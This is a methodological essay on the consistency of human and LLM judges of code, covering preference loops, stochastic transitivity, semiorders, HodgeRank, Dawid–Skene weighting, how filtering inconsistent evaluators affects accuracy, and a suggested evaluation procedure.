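Checking for loops does not replace the repeat test, because an evaluator whose choices contain no loops may still answer differently the next time. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a judge who invents a random ranking and then answers every question in line with it. The coefficient is 1, but the next ranking will be different. They found a milder mismatch among three automated judges. Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable on all four tasks, yet its choices contained the most loops on three of them.

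### Loops from ordinary error

An evaluator can have a stable ranking and still make loops. Suppose their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and they pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. The differences in strength add up, so they pick A over C 84.5% of the time. There are two ways to make a loop:

- A over B, B over C, C over A: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155 = 7.6%
- B over A, C over B, A over C: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845 = 7.6%

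This evaluator therefore makes a loop in about 15% of triads, compared with 25% for a coin-flipper.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a loop among three items is equally likely to run in either direction, whatever the items' strengths. If an evaluator's loops mostly run in one direction, the model doesn't fit, but that alone doesn't prove that their preferences are intransitive. For example, the careful evaluator, who is right 90% of the time on every pair, makes one kind of loop in 8.1% of triads and the other in 0.9%.

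Loops from random error are most common when the programs are close in quality. Pokharel and colleagues prove that if the options are evenly spaced in Bradley–Terry strength, the share of triads that form loops falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of options. This is because most triads in a large set include options that are far apart, which people or models rarely confuse. A low loop rate can therefore mean that the comparisons were easy.

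### When repeated choices form a loop

To separate random error from real intransitivity, researchers need to know how likely the evaluator is to make each choice. They can estimate this by showing each pair many times. Suppose the evaluator chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time. *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review from 2012, defines several standards for the remaining pair, including these two:

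- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** the evaluator chooses A over C at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** the evaluator chooses A over C at least as often as the more frequent of the other two choices.

In the Bradley–Terry example, the 84.5% rate of choosing A over C satisfies both standards. At 60%, only the weak standard would hold, and at 40% neither would. The *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) review adds that choices can be systematically intransitive when different aspects of the options decide different comparisons.

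The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) looked for loops in preferences with gambles in which a better chance of winning came with a smaller prize. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown signs of intransitivity in a preliminary session and offered them each pair of gambles 20 times. The students tended to choose the larger prize when the chances of winning were similar, and the better chance when they were far apart. Some students' choices violated weak stochastic transitivity, which Tversky took as evidence of intransitive preferences.

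Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) objected that someone whose preferences change over time can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever preferring options in a loop. Suppose an evaluator ranks three options A–B–C on the third of days when they care most about correctness, B–C–A on the third when they care most about readability, and C–A–B on the third when they care most about speed. They then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A on two-thirds of days each. These proportions violate weak stochastic transitivity, although the evaluator has a coherent ranking every day.

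Regenwetter and colleagues therefore proposed a different test. No ranking can agree with all three of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if every choice comes from some ranking,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The same limit applies in the opposite direction. Changing rankings can explain the choices if each probability is 65%, which gives a sum of 1.95, but not if each is 75%, which gives a sum of 2.25.

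Choices can also pass the weak standard but fail this test. Suppose an evaluator picks A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, but A over C only 55% of the time. If these choices came from rankings, the first two preferences would hold together at least 90% of the time, so A would beat C at least 90% of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues also argued that researchers had often treated violations of transitivity in a sample of choices as violations by the person. For example, an evaluator who is indifferent between three programs picks each program in a pair half the time, which satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But if they judge each pair 21 times, their majority choices still form a loop a quarter of the time, and more repetitions don't lower that rate. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied tests designed for limits on choice probabilities to earlier data and a new experiment,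 they found little evidence against the view that people's preferences change but remain transitive.

Their objection shows that Tversky's standard does not directly test whether a person's preferences are transitive. But percentages for separate pairs also cannot show that every underlying ranking was coherent. An evaluator who makes a full loop in a third of sessions and flips coins in the rest also chooses each option over the next one in the loop two-thirds of the time. Researchers can distinguish the two evaluators only by looking within sessions, because this one makes loops in half of them and the one with changing priorities makes none. They should therefore keep the answers from each session together.

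In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven language models repeated choices, such as which of two jokes was funnier or whom a runaway car should hit. In nearly every case, the choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than random error around a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. Changing priorities could therefore plausibly explain the models' loops, but this is not evidence about people who evaluate code.

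### Different criteria for different pairs

An evaluator may use different criteria for different pairs. Amidei gives the example of someone who prefers sentence A to B and B to C for their grammar, but prefers C to A for its fluency. These preferences form a loop, although the evaluator has not contradicted themselves about grammar or fluency.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes how to make such loops deliberately. The method takes existing ratings of chatbot answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changes which quality decides each comparison. This produced four sets of 216 to 363 loops each. Ranking the answers by any single quality gives a consistent order, so the loops came entirely from changing the criterion.

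Applying the same rule to every pair does not always prevent loops. Suppose an evaluator scores three programs and picks the one that is better on more criteria:

| Program | Correctness | Readability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If program A beats B on correctness and speed, B beats C on correctness and readability, and C beats A on readability and speed, a reviewer who picks the program with more advantages in each pair will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No fixed weights on the three criteria can reproduce these choices, but counting advantages is a reasonable way to compare two programs.

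Amidei therefore considers transitivity less suitable for vague criteria such as overall quality. This seriously limits its use for code, because public voting sites usually ask which of two programs is better overall. A loop is stronger evidence of unreliable judgement when the question is about one clearly defined quality, such as speed on the same input.

### Differences too small to notice

Evaluators may also miss small differences. Suppose three programs take 100, 108 and 116 milliseconds, and an evaluator notices only differences of at least 10 milliseconds. The evaluator calls the first two a tie and the last two a tie, but prefers the first to the third. These answers would contradict each other if a tie meant "exactly equal."

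In 1956, the mathematician and psychologist Duncan Luce described a type of preference he called a semiorder, in which the evaluator prefers one option only if its advantage exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise calls a tie. Strict preferences in a semiorder are transitive, but ties need not be.

If the evaluator in the example has to choose a winner every time, they will guess on the two close pairs. A quarter of the time, those guesses will form a loop with their correct choice on the third pair. Choosing every winner at random would produce loops at the same rate, even though this evaluator can reliably tell the fastest program from the slowest.

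People's judgements of search results show a pattern that fits such thresholds. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) took 12 web pages for each of 12 search queries and asked crowdworkers which page in each pair was more relevant. At least three people judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They found that 96% of triads were transitive when workers had to choose one page, but only 75% were when workers could también declare a tie.

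The decline came mainly from triads with several ties. The middle column below shows how many would be transitive if "first", "second" and "tie" were equally likely.

| Ties in the triad | Transitive with random answers | Transitive in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 98% |
| One | 50% | 90% |
| Two or three | 14% | 32% |

A semiorder never fails in the first two rows but can fail in the third, where about four-fifths of the failures occurred. But these were majority verdicts, so the pattern does not prove that any individual had a threshold.

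Amidei points out that random answers are transitive 75% of the time without ties but only 48% with them, and suggests that this may explain the difference between Hui and Berberich's two results. Chance explains only part of the difference, because after a correction like the one in Cohen's kappa, the scores are still 0.84 without ties and 0.52 with them.

Kendall and Babington Smith's test assumes no ties. Iida, who adapted it for another method of comparing options, notes that ties make the test harder to apply. Removing the tie option avoids this but encourages guessing. In *Wavelet-Based Fast Decoding of 360-Degree Videos* (2022), viewers compared versions of the same video, and eight made loops because they could not properly tell the versions apart by quality. These viewers may have had ordinary eyesight and judgement, and the versions may have looked alike.

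Some evaluators rarely call a tie even when they are allowed to. Hui and Berberich's crowdworkers called a tie in 39% of judgements, but the four automated judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) did so in only 2% to 7% of comparisons between answers that followed instructions equally well. When the same judges scored each answer separately, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs.

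### Loops in majority votes

The rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B can also belong to three different developers. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a loop, although each developer's own preferences are coherent. This is called Condorcet's cycle, after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who analysed it, though Chawla and colleagues trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections.

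If three evaluators each rank three programs at random, their majority preferences form a loop 5.6% of the time. A loop in pooled preferences is therefore not evidence that any evaluator is inconsistent. Chawla and colleagues' mixture model needed the equivalent of about 2.6 different rankings to fit people's pooled answers to the runaway-car dilemmas.

*The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) notes that participants can agree closely with one another even when each person's preferences form loops. For example, if ten evaluators all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they agree perfectly, but each evaluator's coefficient of consistency is 0. Researchers therefore need to count loops separately for each person before pooling the votes.

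### Splitting comparisons into a ranking and a loop

A triad count does not measure how strongly an evaluator prefers one program to another. HodgeRank, a method that Jiang, Lim, Yao and Ye published in 2011, uses this information to split a set of comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a part that forms loops.

Suppose two evaluators rate how much better the chosen program is than the other, from 0 to 3. A negative number in the last column of the table means they prefer A to C.

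| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First evaluator's answers** | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Ranking part | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Cyclic part | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Second evaluator's answers** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ranking part | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cyclic part | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With three programs, the cyclic part is the average of the three answers. Subtracting it from each answer leaves the ranking part, whose three numbers add up to zero and can therefore be differences between the strengths of the programs. For the first evaluator, strengths of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C reproduce the ranking part exactly. With more programs, a computer finds the strengths whose differences match the answers with the smallest sum of squared errors.

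The sums of squares show the relative size of the two parts. For the first evaluator, the squares add up to 9 for the answers and 3 for the cyclic part, so the cyclic part accounts for a third of the total. For the second, it accounts for 12 out of 14, or 86%. The ranking part still puts A slightly ahead, with B and C tied, but a ranking would be a poor summary of this evaluator's answers.

The first evaluator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, so these preferences form no loop. As *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) explains, preferences can have a cyclic part and still be transitive. The cyclic part here arises because A beats C by only 1, although A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2.

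The result depends on how researchers measure the strength of a preference. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the cyclic part is exactly zero if they use log odds. If they use percentage points above 50%, the three numbers are 20, 20 and −34.5, which add up to 5.5. HodgeRank then finds a small cyclic part even though the choices come from a stable ranking.

Votes that record only the winner cause a similar problem. If each choice counts as 1, even a coherent ranking of three options gives 1, 1 and −1, and the cyclic part accounts for 11% of the total, compared with 100% for a real loop, which gives 1, 1 and 1.

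When some pairs have not been compared, HodgeRank can also detect loops that a triad count misses. Suppose an evaluator prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but has not compared A with C or B with D. No three programs have all been compared with one another, so there are no triads to count. HodgeRank places this loop in a third part, separate from loops among three programs.

### Published loop rates

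No published study seems to report how often people's preferences between programs form loops, perhaps partly because of how votes are usually collected. Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena show two programs for each request, so a voter never compares three programs for the same task. Ratings of single programs cannot reveal loops either, because numerical scores always put the programs in order.

*Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) checked a related kind of consistency by inspecting 384 pairs of code snippets from each of two datasets for conflicting readability ratings that a developer had given to very similar code. Ratings counted as consistent if an observable difference could explain them, even when the researchers themselves disagreed with the developer's taste. This check can reveal erratic ratings, but it does not measure transitivity.

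The best human figures therefore come from judgements of text. In Hui and Berberich's experiment without ties, majority verdicts formed loops in 4% of triads on average, and in 0% to 9% for each query. For individual judges, they cite an earlier experiment by Carterette and colleagues with six trained judges, in which about 1% of triads were loops and no judge exceeded 2%.

Both rates are far below the 25% expected from coin-flipping, but evaluators of code could do worse. Hui and Berberich chose equal numbers of irrelevant, relevant and highly relevant pages, which gave many comparisons a clear answer. They also screened their workers with test questions. Programs that all work and differ mainly in style would be harder to rank.

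Studies of automated judges report loop rates more often, but they use different measures. None of these figures applies to human evaluators.

| Study of automated judges | Measure | Result | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Share of triads that are loops | Under 5% on average | 25% |
| Pokharel and colleagues | Coefficient of consistency | 0.79 to 0.93 | About 0 |
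| Jahan and colleagues | Loops among triads they could test | 4.7% to 15.3% | 50% |
| *Aligning with Logic* | Sets of five summaries without a loop | 82.5% to 96.2% | 11.7% |

The averages can hide large differences between items. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found at least one loop for 33% to 50% of documents, depending on the judge. For one document, 30.4% of a judge's triads were loops, more than random choices would produce on average.

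Pokharel and colleagues' judges were small models that decided which households or patients should receive help first. With hundreds of options, their coefficients correspond to loops in only about 2% to 5% of triads, even though the coefficients seem low.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports loop rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 on long answers to questions. It treats a triad as untestable unless the judge's first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. The paper seems to leave untestable triads out of its rates. This raises the rates, because the first two choices form a chain in every loop but in only some coherent rankings. If the order of the answers was arbitrary, loops would make up about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads.

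The older results in *Aligning with Logic* show that a judge can produce few loops and still be inconsistent. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on summaries, its choices formed no loop in 88.3% of sets of five, but it kept the same choice in only 57.5% of pairs when the order of the two options was swapped. A judge that chooses by position can avoid loops if the options stay in a fixed order, which may explain the difference between the two results. When the same model reasoned before answering, the share of sets without a loop fell to 42.6%.

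## Acting on flagged judgements and preventing them

Researchers have reason to distrust an evaluator's answers if they change when a question is repeated, change with the order of the programs on screen, or form a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers can then ask again, have someone else decide, give the answer less weight, drop it, or drop the evaluator. None of these responses catches a bias that produces no contradictions, and some give such a bias more influence.

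### What each response does to the answers

Suppose an evaluator picks the better of two programs 80% of the time and sees every pair twice, with independent errors. The two answers will differ on 32% of pairs, and on those pairs the first answer is right half the time.

| Response to two different answers | Pairs that still have an answer | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first answer | 100% | 80% |
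| Ask a third time and take the majority | 100% | 90% |
| Drop the pair for this evaluator | 68% | 94% |

Dropping contradictory pairs of answers leaves the most accurate ones, but it exaggerates preferences and so overstates the gap between models in a ranking. Suppose an evaluator chooses model X's program over model Y's 60% of the time. Across two answers, the evaluator chooses X's both times in 36% of pairs and Y's both times in 16%, so X wins 69% of the pairs that remain. Counting each answer as half a vote avoids this, because contradictory answers cancel out and X still wins 60% of the vote.

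A third answer will usually help less than the table suggests, because someone who misread a line once may misread it again. The request for a third answer should look like any other question, because an evaluator who learns that researchers doubted an earlier answer may take this as a hint to change it.

Dropping the evaluator also discards that person's good answers. This makes sense if the person probably wasn't reading the code, but one mismatch is poor evidence of that, since the fairly good evaluator in this example fails about one repeat in three.

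### Separate verdicts followed by discussion

Researchers can also bring several evaluators together to settle their differences. In *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), three experts judged whether each of three AI coding agents had met 365 requirements across 55 small AI-development tasks. In the first round, the experts discussed basic standards but had few instructions, because the researchers wanted to capture the biases of ordinary evaluation. This round took 58 hours of work in total. In the second round, the experts showed one another their evidence and argued until they agreed on every requirement, which took another 28.5 hours.

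Before the discussion, any two experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements. The table counts a verdict as an error if it differs from the final consensus.

| Agent under evaluation | Errors of the three experts | Errors of their majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 7%, 8% and 17% | 5% |
| GPT-Pilot | 9%, 13% and 24% | 6% |
| OpenHands | 10%, 11% and 22% | 6% |

Three people answering yes or no always produce a majority, so the last column shows how often the discussion overturned that majority. This happened about 61 times in 1,095 verdicts, and each change took about 28 minutes of people's time. There was no oracle to check whether the changes were improvements, and one persuasive expert could have talked the other two out of a right answer.

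The consensus also hides mistakes that all three experts made, because a shared mistake would normally become part of the consensus and count as correct. On GPT-Pilot, the majority was wrong 6.0% of the time, close to the 5.7% expected if the experts' errors were independent, but this does not establish that they made separate mistakes.

Zhuge and colleagues recommend discussion for small panels because the alternative, a majority vote among more than five experts, is expensive. A first round of separate judgements also matters, because without it nobody could tell whether three people had reached the same verdict independently or two had followed the first to speak.

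### One person decides

A single adjudicator is cheaper and applies the same standard to every dispute, but any bias that person has affects every disputed label. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), language models labelled 90 patches using written rules, the three authors each checked 30, and the first author ruled on every proposed change. The paper discloses that he also develops the software whose review step motivated the study. The numbers suggest that the authors divided the patches among themselves without overlap. If so, each patch had only one human checker, and we can't calculate how often people would have agreed on the labels.

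In another part of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified the contents of code reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, then settled their disagreements, and no person checked the results. An adjudicator should not be a party to the dispute, and ideally should not know who gave which verdict or which model wrote the code.

### Weighting evaluators by their estimated reliability

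In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how reliable several observers are when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to code, their model gives each evaluator two rates: H, the chance of accepting a right program, and F, the chance of accepting a wrong one. It assumes that once we know whether a program is right, one evaluator's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. If π is the share of programs that are right, then

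P(program is right, given the verdicts) = πR / (πR + (1 − π)W)

To get R, multiply together H for every evaluator who accepted the program and 1 − H for every evaluator who rejected it. W is the same product with F in place of H. Since nobody knows H, F or π at the start, a computer works them out in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each program as the provisional truth.
2. Estimate π, and estimate each evaluator's H and F from how often they accepted the provisionally right and wrong programs.
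3. Recalculate the probability that each program is right, and return to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

If an evaluator is equally accurate on correct and incorrect programs, each of their verdicts has a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 0.41 at 60% and zero at 50%, so one evaluator who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. Weighting by estimated accuracy is better than weighting by a count of contradictions, which measures only consistency.

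The estimate fails when evaluators share a bias. Suppose five people compare pairs of programs, length has nothing to do with which program is better, and three of the five always pick the longer one. The other two are careful and right 90% of the time. The longer program wins every majority vote, so step 2 rates the three biased evaluators as perfect. The careful ones agree with the provisional truth only half the time, as random guessers would, so step 3 gives them no weight. The computer then reports 100% confidence that the longer program is better in every pair.

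The model can go wrong even when biased evaluators are a minority. With two biased evaluators and three careful ones, the votes are more probable if length determines the true answer than if correctness does, because the two biased evaluators always agree with each other. The result then depends on where the computation starts. The model assumes that evaluators have only the truth in common, so it treats a shared preference for length as agreement about the truth.

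Pairs with known answers reveal a bias if the biased choice is wrong on some of them. On ten pairs where an oracle shows that the shorter program is better, someone who always picks the longer one gets every answer wrong. A careful evaluator who is right 80% of the time would get eight or more wrong in only about one of every 13,000 such sets of ten.

### When filtering lowers accuracy

Dropping evaluators who contradict themselves can do harm for the same reason. Suppose 60 careful evaluators are right 80% of the time and 40 others always pick the longer program. If the longer program is better in half the pairs, those 40 are right 50% of the time, and average accuracy across all 100 is 68%.

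A consistency test flags 30% of the careful evaluators, regardless of how accurate they are, and none of the others. Dropping the flagged evaluators leaves 42 careful ones and all 40 biased ones. Average accuracy falls to

(42 × 80% + 40 × 50%) / 82 = 65.4%

The share of right answers falls most on pairs where the shorter program is better, from 48% to 41%.

Dropping people raises average accuracy only if they are less accurate than the group. Coin-flippers are less accurate, and they often fail consistency tests. The next table adds them to the same 100 people. A single repeat test flags half the coin-flippers. A rule that flags anyone who fails more than seven of 20 repeat tests flags 87% of them. Both rules flag about 30% of the careful evaluators.

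| Coin-flippers added | Accuracy without filtering | After one repeat test | After 20 repeat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.0% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| 60 | 61.3% | 61.3% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 59.0% | 59.5% | 63.3% |

With one repeat test, filtering helps only if more than 60 people answer at random. With 20 tests, that threshold falls to about 21. Whether to filter therefore depends on how many people answer at random and how many share a consistent bias, and a consistency test can help estimate only the first number.

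Dropping individual answers works better than dropping evaluators, because a careful evaluator's contradictory answers are less accurate than the rest. If researchers show every pair twice and drop only the contradictory answers, average accuracy in the original group of 100 rises from 68% to 72%. The whole gain comes from pairs in which the longer program is better, where accuracy rises from 88% to 97%. On the other pairs it falls from 48% to 47.5%, because the biased evaluators now give half of the remaining answers.

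### A bias that raised consistency

*Bias in the Loop*, an audit of automated judges, shows that a bias can make answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Language models chose between a correct and an incorrect program. In some runs they also received a note that the first assistant "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and the second sounds hesitant, but the programs stayed the same. The figures below are for code generation and a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

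| | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice in two identical runs | 58.6% | 86.1% |
| Accuracy when the first program is right | 61.0% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy when the second program is right | 44.3% | 8.4% |
| Average of the two accuracies | 52.6% | 50.5% |

The judge's decisions became far more repeatable because it nearly always chose the program with the flattering note. A researcher who selected the setup with the more repeatable decisions would have selected the one in which the judge mostly ignored the code.

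A GPT model showed a similar pattern when choosing between software tests. A note that the first answer included "rich formatting and engaging trivia" raised its consistency from 69.9% to 81.6%, while accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.0%. To save money, the researchers tested this model only with the right answer first. The note seems to have made the model choose that answer less often, so accuracy might have risen if the note had been about the wrong one.

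People may react differently to such notes, and the same confident-tone note barely changed the consistency of the other two model judges on code generation. Still, the audit shows that bias can raise consistency, so researchers who see a rise should check accuracy before treating it as an improvement.

### Dropping the items people disagree about

Researchers sometimes drop disputed items and keep the evaluators. Liu and colleagues did this for the developer-preference part of CodePrefBench, starting with 309 tasks and keeping the 145 pairs without conflicting choices. This gives a benchmark clearer answers but makes them look more certain than they are.

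Suppose 70% of developers prefer the first program in a pair and 30% prefer the second. Three randomly chosen developers will all agree 37% of the time, and when they do, they will favour the first program 93% of the time. A preference can therefore enter the benchmark as unanimous even though 30% of developers disagree with it.

Keeping only the pairs on which developers agree also favours pairs decided by a shared bias. Three developers with no preference between two equally good programs will all pick the same one 25% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of picking the longer one, they will agree 52% of the time, so such pairs are about twice as likely to be kept.

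Liu and colleagues rightly give no human accuracy for the 145 pairs, because the developers' agreement determined the correct answers. Researchers who need clear cases can still select them, but they should also publish the split votes, which show how much developers' preferences differ.

### Better evidence before anyone answers

Running the code is the most direct way to improve judgements of correctness. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this on automated judges. For each of 310 difficult competition problems, they paired an existing correct solution with a failing program from GPT-4. One judge, based on GPT-3.5, picked the correct program 31% of the time, and another with much more detailed instructions 38%. Both did worse than guessing, possibly because they preferred the style of GPT-4's code.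 With a tool that ran the programs, the judges reached 71% and 72%.

On simple problems, where strong judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the tool lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that running the code added noise. If people behave similarly, running the code will help most when its appearance is misleading. It will help less if evaluators write tests that are too easy, as they did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so researchers should supply difficult tests where they can.

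Hiding the author's name takes almost no effort and removes the effect of the label. In a small sample, random ordering can still put one item of a pair first more often than the other. Showing each pair in one order to half the evaluators and in the reverse order to the other half balances the positions exactly.

Evaluators given stated criteria know which features to ignore. Liu and colleagues tested the value of such criteria on two of their own preference models, which they had trained to compare programs on a named criterion. When they removed the criterion, average accuracy fell from 75.7% to 70.6% for one model and from 73.5% to 63.2% for the other, with the largest losses on security. Accuracy on correctness rose slightly for the first model. Part of the loss may be due to the unfamiliar prompt, so the result is weak evidence about human evaluators.

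In the same experiments, adding comments back to the code lowered the models' accuracy at judging correctness, from 63.0% to 59.1% in one case and from 59.5% to 53.3% in the other. These models had trained on code without comments, but the result is at least consistent with removing comments when judging whether a program works.

### Critiques written by a model

Evaluators can also get help from a model that looks for problems. In the best-known early test, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to write comments on faulty code. For most of the training data, contractors put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one, so they knew which bug a good critique should mention when they later compared critiques of that code.

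Other contractors then reviewed code either alone or with pre-filled comments from CriticGPT that they could edit, delete or add to. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Reviews written with CriticGPT's help left out fewer serious problems than reviews written alone. They also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own reviews.

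McAleese and colleagues think the contractors missed bugs mainly because their reviews were shorter, and less because they lacked knowledge or the bugs were difficult. They also found that critiques with more claims are more likely to include both the real bug and a false alarm. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving people a longer list to check.

CriticGPT reviewed answers, most of them not about code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it named a problem, a second contractor agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second contractors who had no critique marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT named a problem. If it did so in a quarter of all answers, the downgrades would amount to 6% of the total, the same as without it. Also,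 no oracle confirmed that the downgraded answers deserved lower ratings.

McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases and add new, consistent ones. Their model is now two years old, and current models can find bugs that it would have missed, but people may still struggle to tell a true criticism from a false one. In a later experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, AI-written explanations of assertions did not improve accuracy overall, and low-quality explanations made programmers more confident than no explanation did.

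AI reviewers may also direct attention to a narrower set of problems than human reviewers do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyses 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, while human reviewers also asked about testing, checked their understanding and shared knowledge. An evaluator who relies on an AI critique may therefore give little thought to questions that the AI seldom raises. Code also grew more in size and complexity when developers adopted an AI suggestion than when they adopted a human one. This doesn't show that the AI's advice was worse, because the suggestions may have addressed different problems.

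### Accuracy or a shared anchor

AI help can make evaluators agree more without making them more accurate. In a controlled study presented in April 2026, people gave more than 2,400 ratings of AI-written code in five programming languages, for qualities such as readability and modularity. Some received AI feedback on how to apply the rating guidelines. With feedback, Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the ratings move together, rose by as much as 0.19. The researchers attribute the rise to clearer guidelines and say the feedback preserved useful differences of opinion.

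That may be right, because people who interpret "modular" in the same way should agree more. But alpha would also rise if everyone moved towards the AI's opinion. With feedback, ratings of readability and understandability correlated at 0.85, which the researchers treat as a sign of better ratings. The two qualities are closely related, but a general impression of the code could also produce a high correlation, as Hosking and colleagues found with ratings of text.

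Suppose three evaluators are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They then all follow advice that is right 85% of the time.

| | Without advice | With shared advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each evaluator | 80% | 85% |
| Agreement between two evaluators | 68% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 90% | 85% |

Each of the three evaluators improves and they come to agree perfectly, but the group's verdict gets worse because they no longer correct one another's mistakes. The Dawid–Skene model would rate all three as perfect.

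Advice may increase agreement between evaluators because it clarifies the guidelines or because it anchors their verdicts. To test this, researchers could include programs with known faults, record each evaluator's verdict before showing the advice, and make the advice wrong for a random selection of programs. If the advice only clarifies the guidelines, evaluators should reject it when it is wrong. If they follow wrong advice as readily as correct advice, the gain in agreement is mostly anchoring. Readability has no correct answer to check verdicts against, so researchers could instead measure how long other developers take to understand or change the code.

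### An order of work

Researchers should choose their exclusion rules before they see the results. Suppose they try five reasonable rules on data with no real effect and report whichever gives a significant result. If the five results were independent, the chance of a false finding would be 23% instead of 5%. Real rules overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%. A sound procedure would run as follows:

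1. Write down the question and the criteria. Ask about one quality at a time where possible, and allow ties.
2. Fix the exclusion rules, including every threshold. Simulate how many careful, careless and biased evaluators each rule would remove.
3. Hide who wrote each program, balance the order on screen, and give evaluators a way to run the code.
4. Mix in programs with known answers, including pairs in which the longer or more confidently explained program is the worse one.
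5. Show some pairs again later, in the same order and in reverse.
6. Record every evaluator's own verdict before any discussion or AI critique.
7. Apply the exclusion rules without checking which model benefits. Use the programs with known answers to test whether the people and answers removed really were less accurate.
8. Send the disputes that remain to an adjudicator who doesn't know which model wrote the code or who gave which verdict, and keep the original verdicts.
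9. Report the results with and without the exclusions, along with the number of judgements that each rule removed for each model. If the two versions put different models first, say that the ranking depends on the exclusions.
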